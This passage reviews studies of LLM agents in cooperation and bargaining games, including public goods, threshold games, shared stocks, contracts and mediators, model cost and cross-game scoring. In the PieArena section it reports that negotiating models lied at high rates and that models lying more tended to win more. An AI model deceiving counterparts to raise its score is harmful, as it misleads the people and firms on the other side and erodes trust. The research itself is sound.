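before any rewards and punishments. For GPT-4o, which never punished, this gives 48.2, almost exactly what its agents earned. For o3-mini at high effort it gives 47.5, but the agents earned only 37.0. Rewards merely move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each punishment token destroys four. On this arithmetic, punishment cost each agent more than 10 tokens a round. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished at all.

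The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, while the other results are averages of five. An early conflict between agents could make a single run quite different from a typical one.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the reasons that agents gave for their choices. Agents that became less cooperative over time were 32 percentage points more likely than cooperative ones to appeal to a Nash equilibrium. Cooperative agents were 63 points more likely to mention encouraging cooperation. An o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions, it would earn the most by contributing nothing. This is correct, because in a group of seven an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, but stated reasons don't always reveal what caused a decision.

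### When reasoning helps the group

In Deal or No Deal, a player gets nothing unless its claim fits with its partner's, and it can often raise its own score by finding out which items its partner doesn't care about. An agent that thinks harder about its own score therefore has reasons to look for a deal that suits both. In the linear public good without sanctions, however, thinking harder about its own score leads an agent to conclude that it should give nothing.

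Sanctions weaken this contrast. An agent that contributes all 20 tokens loses about 15 after getting back its share of the pool, while a free-rider that receives six punishment tokens loses 18. So a selfish agent should contribute if its group punishes free-riders heavily enough. But o1-mini joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, so it often didn't face that threat.

The energy experiment partly supports an explanation based on structure. Patient customers had a selfish reason to preserve the reserve, and longer reasoning helped Gemini do so, but not GPT or Grok. The item-allocation results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because larger reasoning budgets didn't reliably help even though their game resembles Deal or No Deal.

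The two reasoning studies also differ in other ways. Hakimov and colleagues mostly compared the same model with reasoning on and off. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared different models, so the o1 models may have contributed less because of some other part of their training. Hakimov and colleagues also gave their models an easier task, with two players who could talk instead of seven who couldn't. A cleaner test would have the same model play both games with reasoning on and off, with the same number of players and the same chance to talk.

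Threshold games would be a useful third case because reasoning could help and harm in the same round. An agent needs to add up the contributions correctly to see that the pool is 12 units short. But an agent that can do this can also work out that the pool may reach the target without its own 2 units. GPT-5.6 Luna's groups often failed in that situation.

### Paying for a larger model

A more capable agent usually costs more to run, and none of the payoffs so far include that cost. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, combine the two in a measure they call net gain:

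$$g = \frac{v + \lambda(1 - c)}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here $v$ is the agent's payoff, scaled from 0 to 1, and $c$ is its cost, scaled from 0 for the cheapest model in the comparison to 1 for the most expensive. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$, so cost counts as much as payoff.

In one study, ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters played five classic games. Each pair of models played 300 single-round games without conversation. Larger models earned slightly more, with a correlation of 0.37 between size and payoff. With cost included, the correlation was −0.54, so smaller models tended to do better.

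The table gives average payoffs, multiplied by 100, for four of the ten models.

| Model | Chicken | Colonel Blotto | Cournot duopoly | Stag hunt | Vickrey auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 50.5 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |

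In Colonel Blotto, two players spread their forces over several battlefields, and whatever one wins the other loses. All ten models averaged close to 50. In the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a player should bid what the item is worth to it. The 3-billion-parameter Granite model always did this, so larger models could not improve on it.

Size mattered most in the Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and larger total output lowers the price. The correlation there was 0.66, compared with 0.12 in the stag hunt, which rewards players for choosing the same cooperative action. But a model can earn a high payoff in the duopoly while reducing the firms' joint profit. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If each firm makes 3 units, each earns 18. If one firm raises its output to 4.5, it earns 20.25 and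 its rival only 13.50, so their joint profit falls from 36 to 33.75. Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively in this game, while most Granite and Mistral models held back. Some of the larger models' success may therefore have come at the expense of cooperative opponents.

Even within one model family, aggressive play didn't consistently rise or fall with size. In the game of Chicken, each player can yield or dare, and the worst outcome is for both to dare. Granite's 8-billion-parameter model dared in 96% of rounds, while its 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

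The advantage of small models depends heavily on $\lambda$, the weight given to cost. The smallest Granite model has a duopoly payoff of 0.26, and the largest Llama model has 0.489. If these are the cheapest and most expensive models in the comparison, then at $\lambda = 1$ Granite has a net gain of 0.63 and Llama only about 0.24. Llama would be ahead only if $\lambda$ were below 0.23.

The scale for $c$ also doesn't account for how much money is at stake. The most expensive model gets a cost of 1 whether it costs a fraction of a cent more than the cheapest or $100 more. In the duopoly, Mammadli and colleagues report average usage costs below a tenth of a cent for all their model-selection methods. For a firm that makes millions of small trades, differences that small could matter as much as the payoffs, but they hardly matter for the three firms dividing computing time worth $1,200. Each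 of those firms would do better to compare the extra dollars its agent wins with the extra dollars the agent costs.

Mammadli and colleagues also tested whether software could choose a model for each round without knowing which opponent it faced. The best method tried different models and gradually favoured those that had done well. In the duopoly, it reached an average net gain of 0.48, less than a firm would have gained by always using Llama 3.1 8B. Software that knew each opponent and every model's results against it would have reached 0.81. Much of an agent's value in that game therefore depended on its opponent, which an overall capability rating can't show.

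## What several games show that one bargaining task hides

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated cases from MBA negotiation courses with business students who were finishing such a course. In one case, the students sold a property to GPT-5, and the two sides bargained only over price. GPT-5 took an average of 60% of the surplus over 68 completed deals. In another case, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated seven terms. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and they took 54% of the surplus over 40 completed deals, a lead that could be due to chance.

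Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained students. The price result may be partly due to GPT-5's role as the buyer, since it never played the seller.

An agent's share of the surplus doesn't show whether the agent lied to get it. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win more. Lie rates also depended on what was being negotiated. For o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, the rate was 6% in negotiations over several issues and 47% when price was the only issue, possibly because price bargaining relies on claims about costs and other offers that nobody can check. A firm that picks the agent with the largest share may therefore be picking a deceptive one.

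In every PieArena case, two sides divide the gains from a deal that either can refuse. A firm can't learn from these results whether GPT-5 would limit what it takes from a shared stock when it needs no one's consent, or whether it would pay the last few dollars that a joint project needs.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini on three games: a linear public good, a threshold game and a shared stock. They asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, rather than choose a move in every round. Each model wrote 512 strategies per game under collective instructions and 512 under selfish ones, for a total of 9,216.

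An operator can read such a strategy before using it. Programs also take almost no compute to run, so the researchers could put up to 256 agents in a group. But a program can't revise its plan if the game develops in a way its author didn't foresee.

Each game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents can't talk to each other. In every round, each agent chooses whether to cooperate, then learns how many of the others cooperated but not which ones.

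A typical collective strategy that Claude wrote for the linear public good contributes in the first round. It keeps contributing as long as at least half of the other players do, and contributes a quarter of the time even if almost nobody else does. A typical selfish strategy from GPT contributes nothing in the first round. It starts contributing only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row, and stops for good after fewer than half have contributed for two rounds in a row. If every player uses this strategy, nobody ever contributes.

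### The most robust model changes with the game

Willis and colleagues tested how well each model's strategies work together. They formed groups with every possible mix of the model's collective and selfish strategies and measured each group's total payoff.

In the linear public good, Gemini was the most robust. Its groups did well even when all their strategies were selfish, because many of Gemini's selfish strategies start by cooperating. For Claude and GPT, the total payoff dropped sharply when only about 40% of the strategies were collective, and all-selfish GPT groups earned close to the minimum.

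Gemini also did well with the shared stock in groups of four, whatever the mixture. But in groups of 64, even its all-collective groups reached only 50% of the possible range. All-collective Claude and GPT groups did well at every size.

In the threshold game, each player that doesn't contribute keeps 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the players contribute. A group of four earns 10 in total if two players contribute, 8 if all four do, 4 if nobody does and 3 if only one does. Collective strategies contributed too much. When Willis and colleagues ran them against every possible history of play in a shorter four-player game, GPT's collective strategies contributed 91% of the time, Claude's 79% and Gemini's 70%. Groups therefore did best when about half of their strategies were selfish. Claude was the most robust, since its groups needed only about 40% collective strategies to do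 well, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

A firm that tested only the linear public good would choose Gemini, and might then use it to manage a large shared stock, where it did worst. Instructing agents to be altruistic helps the group in the linear game, but in the threshold game it makes them contribute to protection that the group already has.

### Imitation in small and large groups

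Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an instruction for their agent. After several games, each user compares results with a randomly chosen user and may copy that user's choice. If the two payoffs are $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, user $i$ copies user $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

This chance is 50% if they earned the same and 73% if the difference is as large as possible, so success influences the choice but doesn't fully determine it. A few users also switch at random. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest.

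| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups can protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only collective agents. If half of all users give collective instructions, this happens in one in 16 groups of four. The agents in these groups earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 practically never contains only collective agents, so selfish agents almost always have cooperators to exploit.

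The instruction users give matters less than the table suggests. In the shared-stock game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and about half of those gave it selfish instructions. Gemini's selfish strategies preserve the stock in small groups, so users could copy them without much harm.

Group size also changes the incentives. In the linear game, a giver in a group of 64 gets back only 0.03 of each unit it contributes, so some of the fall from 65% to 4% would probably occur even if all-collective groups formed by chance as often at the larger size. Varying the strength of copying changed the figures, but larger groups still carried more risk. Willis and colleagues treat the results as a warning about where imitation could lead, not as a forecast.

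### Predicting results on team projects

Games would be more useful if they predicted how well agents do real work. Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models play six games and then write scientific reports. In each report project, four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset one after another and drew their computing from one shared budget. The researchers ran more than 17,000 projects and had another model rate the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

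The table shows how behaviour in each game related to the ratings, controlling for model size and scores on three standard benchmarks.

| More of this behaviour in a game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Contributions to a threshold | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Withdrawals from a pool to build team output | Lower | Lower | Lower |
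| Extraction from a common pool | Lower | Higher | No clear difference |
| Extraction when players can punish it | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Contributions to the group's public good | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts its performance in teams. The profile is informative, but it doesn't reduce to a single trait of cooperativeness, because models that gave more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

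Withdrawals from the pool are the only behaviour related in the same direction to all three ratings, and they aren't obviously selfish. In that game, a withdrawal lowers the withdrawing player's own payoff, and the project fails if every player withdraws less than 6 units. Withdrawing 6 is therefore better for the group than withdrawing 5, although withdrawing 10 is wasteful.

The evidence is also weaker than 17,000 projects would suggest. Each model has only one profile, so the comparison rests on 41 models, and the regression uses 11 measures of each. The regression doesn't control for other differences between models, and its error margins are probably too narrow. It estimates large, opposite effects on quality for extraction with punishment and extraction without it, which can happen when two measures are too similar for a regression to separate. The agents on each project also shared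 the goal of a good report, whereas agents for different firms may have different goals.

One pass through all six games took 1.5 minutes at the median, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single report project, so a firm could use the games to decide which models to test for longer.

### Unfamiliar partners

A model can also do well on games it knows and poorly on new ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, which tested this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and differed only in the code around it, such as memory and arithmetic tools.

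The teams practised on public scenarios in five settings. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, or played classic games on a reality show. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 new scenarios with partners the teams had not seen. In some scenarios most players were copies of the submitted agent, and in others a single copy played with unfamiliar agents.

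The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst to the best possible result. It approached 0.9 in one scenario and was below 0.5 in most. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline designed to act rationally. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during practice, so some teams probably fitted their code to the public scenarios.

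A current model would very likely score higher than Gemma 2. But the drop in scores between practice and the final test is a problem for any published set of games, because developers can tune their agents to those games.

Other weaknesses recur across games. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares LLM agents' play with calculated Nash equilibria in auctions, markets and public goods games, and tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much, were swayed by opening numbers, gave in to pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

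Distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of harm, however, because its meaning depends on the game. An agent that bids too much in an auction hurts its own user. In a linear public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, so a group that contributes everything is as far from equilibrium as possible but much better off than it would be at equilibrium.

### Contracts, mediators and repetition

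A remedy that works in one game may also fail in another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several remedies in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's claims. It tested six agents, each prompted to maximise its own points, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

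In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other player does, so each player does better by cooperating.

A mediator can achieve the same without payments. Players may let it choose for them, and it announces in advance that it will cooperate if both let it choose and defect if only one does, so a player that hands over its choice can't be exploited. The agents had to propose contracts or mediators themselves and vote on them.

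The other remedies, repetition and reputation, let players respond to past behavior. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees what its new partner did earlier.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the agents that earned more. They couldn't calculate this for reputation.

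| Remedy | Six agents equally common | After users move to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria with repetition, contracts, mediators or the fuller kind of reputation, and theory doesn't determine which one agents will reach. Reputation did badly because the agents hardly rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

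Competition for users destroyed cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups but made it almost complete in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because both studies repeat their games. Tewolde and colleagues' agents met only one or two partners, saw what each of them did, and didn't know which round would be the last. An agent could therefore punish a particular defector, whereas withholding cooperation in an anonymous group of 64 punishes everyone.

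None of the four games has a threshold or a stock that can run out. The closest thing to a threshold is in the stag hunt, which the researchers added as a check, where a player who cooperates alone loses out. Contracts were the best remedy elsewhere, but they were the only remedy that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Players also have less need for a contract when they already want the same outcome and need only confidence in each other.

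### What else differs between games

When an agent behaves well in one game and badly in another, the structure of the good is only one possible reason, because the games usually also differ in wording, payoffs and difficulty. For example, the three bargaining games in Zhang and colleagues' scaling study differ in their rules for making a deal as well as in their goods.

Wording can matter a lot, as it did when Curvo and colleagues recast the fishery as a house full of trash without changing the mathematics. It can even change what an instruction means. Willis and colleagues asked for collective strategies with four different words: altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial. In the shared-stock game, but not in the others, all three models responded to "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those for the other three words.

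Another possible explanation is that the agents are more familiar with some games than others. The agents in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly because that game appears so often in training text.

A game's name can also mislead. The common-pool game that Kumar and colleagues used has ten players, who can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100. The game triples whatever remains and divides it equally. If player $i$ takes $x_i$, its payoff is

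$$x_i + 0.3\,\Bigl(100 - \sum_j x_j\Bigr)$$

Now let $g_i = 10 - x_i$ be the amount that a player leaves in the pool. The payoff becomes

$$10 - g_i + 0.3\sum_j g_j$$

which is a linear public good. Nothing regrows, and no player's share of the remainder depends on what it took. If a model plays this game differently from a linear public good with the same numbers, the difference can only come from the description. People may also see a difference between providing something and preserving it, and Gächter and his co-authors have studied both forms of cooperation in experiments.

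The objection is strongest against comparisons of average scores. Kumar and colleagues found that play was close to the Pareto optimum 64% of the time when the lowest effort set everyone's payoff, but only 0.5% of the time in the common-pool game. The first game may be easier, since no player gains by free-riding when everyone else makes the full effort.

In large groups, Gemini went from the most robust model in the linear public good to the least robust with the shared stock. This change is hard to explain by difficulty alone, because a harder game should make every model do worse but leave their order roughly the same. Willis and colleagues also used the same format, number of rounds and choice of two moves in all three games. Their result still doesn't prove that structure is the cause, because one model may react more strongly than another to a word such as "resource".

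### Changing one property at a time

A cleaner test would change only the property in question. *CoopEval* does this for remedies by changing the mechanism while keeping the models and games the same, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*.

Economists have varied the structure of the good itself in experiments with human players. *The Role of Rivalry* (Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud, 2006) compared a public good with a common-pool resource. The group's best outcome was the same in both games, but the self-interested equilibria differed. In a working paper on the experiment, Maier-Rigaud and Apesteguia (2004) report that players in both games started fairly close to the group's best outcome and then drifted to the equilibrium of their own game. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) studied thresholds by adding a minimum total contribution to a linear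 public good. Cadsby and Maynes later varied the threshold, the reward and the refund separately.

The same approach would work with LLM agents. Suppose four agents have 10 units each and can keep them or put them to a shared use. If they put in $X$ units altogether, the shared use produces

$$5X - 0.1X^2$$

The group does best with $X = 20$. If each agent puts in 5, the output is 60 and each agent ends with 20. If nobody puts in anything, each keeps 10.

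The output then follows one of three rules, each creating a different kind of good. Under the first, everyone gets an equal share whatever they put in, as with a public good. Under the second, each agent's share is proportional to the units it put in, which makes the good rivalrous, like a fishing ground. The third divides the output equally but sets a threshold, so the output is 60 if the total put in is at least 20 and zero otherwise.

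| Rule | Best for the group | Equilibrium | Payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 units each | 1.25 units each | 14.4 each |
| Shares in proportion to use | 5 units each | 8 units each | 16.4 each |
| Equal shares, with a minimum of 20 | 5 units each | Exactly 20 in total, or nothing | 20 each on average, or 10 |

The agents put in too little under the first rule and too much under the second, even though total output depends on $X$ in the same way under both. Under the third, they can reach the best outcome without giving up anything, but they can also get stuck at zero.

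Self-play might not reveal any of this. An agent that always splits equally, as many models did in the collective-risk games, would put in 5 units under all three rules and look perfect each time. Scripted partners would make the problem visible. If the other three put in 6 units each, a self-interested agent should put in nothing under the first rule, all 10 under the second, and 2 under the third. An agent that cares about the group's total should put in 2 under every rule. An agent that still puts in 5 isn't responding to its partners.

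Researchers could test divisibility by allowing only contributions of 0 or 10 units in the threshold version. The group can still reach 20, but two agents have to contribute all 10 of their units and end with 15, while the other two end with 25.

Researchers could separate the effects of structure and wording by presenting each version as a story about fishing, as a story about household chores, and in neutral terms. If an agent's play changes with the story but not with the rule, the wording is responsible. Letting one agent control all 40 units would show whether it had understood the rules. Each version would need many rounds, because the human players played similarly at first and diverged only with experience.

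### Putting scores on one scale

Even a clean comparison between games needs a common scale. Dollars, fish and points can't be compared directly, so most studies rescale each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled scores depend on which outcome counts as 0.

Willis and colleagues set the zero point of their score at the lowest total the game allows. In the linear game and the shared stock, a group reaches that minimum when nobody cooperates. In the threshold game the minimum is lower than that, because the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, which wastes every contribution made. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes to the threshold game earns 64, where the minimum is 33 and the maximum is 160. It therefore scores 24%, slightly more than the 23% that groups of 64 averaged after imitation.

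The table restates the welfare figures so that 0% means nobody cooperates, which is how *CoopEval* sets its scale.

| Game | Groups of 4, original scale | Groups of 4, restated | Groups of 64, original scale | Groups of 64, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 65% | 65% | 4% | 4% |
| Threshold | 57% | 50% | 23% | −2% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 91% | 15% | 15% |

Large groups seem to do best in the threshold game on the original scale, but on the restated scale they do worst there and would have been slightly better off if nobody had contributed. Both scales are valid, but comparisons between games should use the same one.

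Ranking agents avoids the need to choose a scale for their scores. Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings because random changes to each scenario made raw scores hard to compare. These ratings show which agent tends to do better, but not whether both are close to the best possible result or far below it.

The group's payoff and the agent's own payoff also need separate scores. Under contracts, the Gemini agent without reasoning averaged 1.14 on *CoopEval*'s scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. It earned that much only because contracts moved points to it from other agents. The average over all six agents was 0.80.

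Averaging a model's scores over several games hides how much they differ from game to game. A model that scores 0.9 in a shared-stock game and 0.1 in a threshold game has the same average as one that scores 0.5 in both. The second model is the better choice for a firm whose agent will mostly help fund joint projects, which resemble the threshold game.
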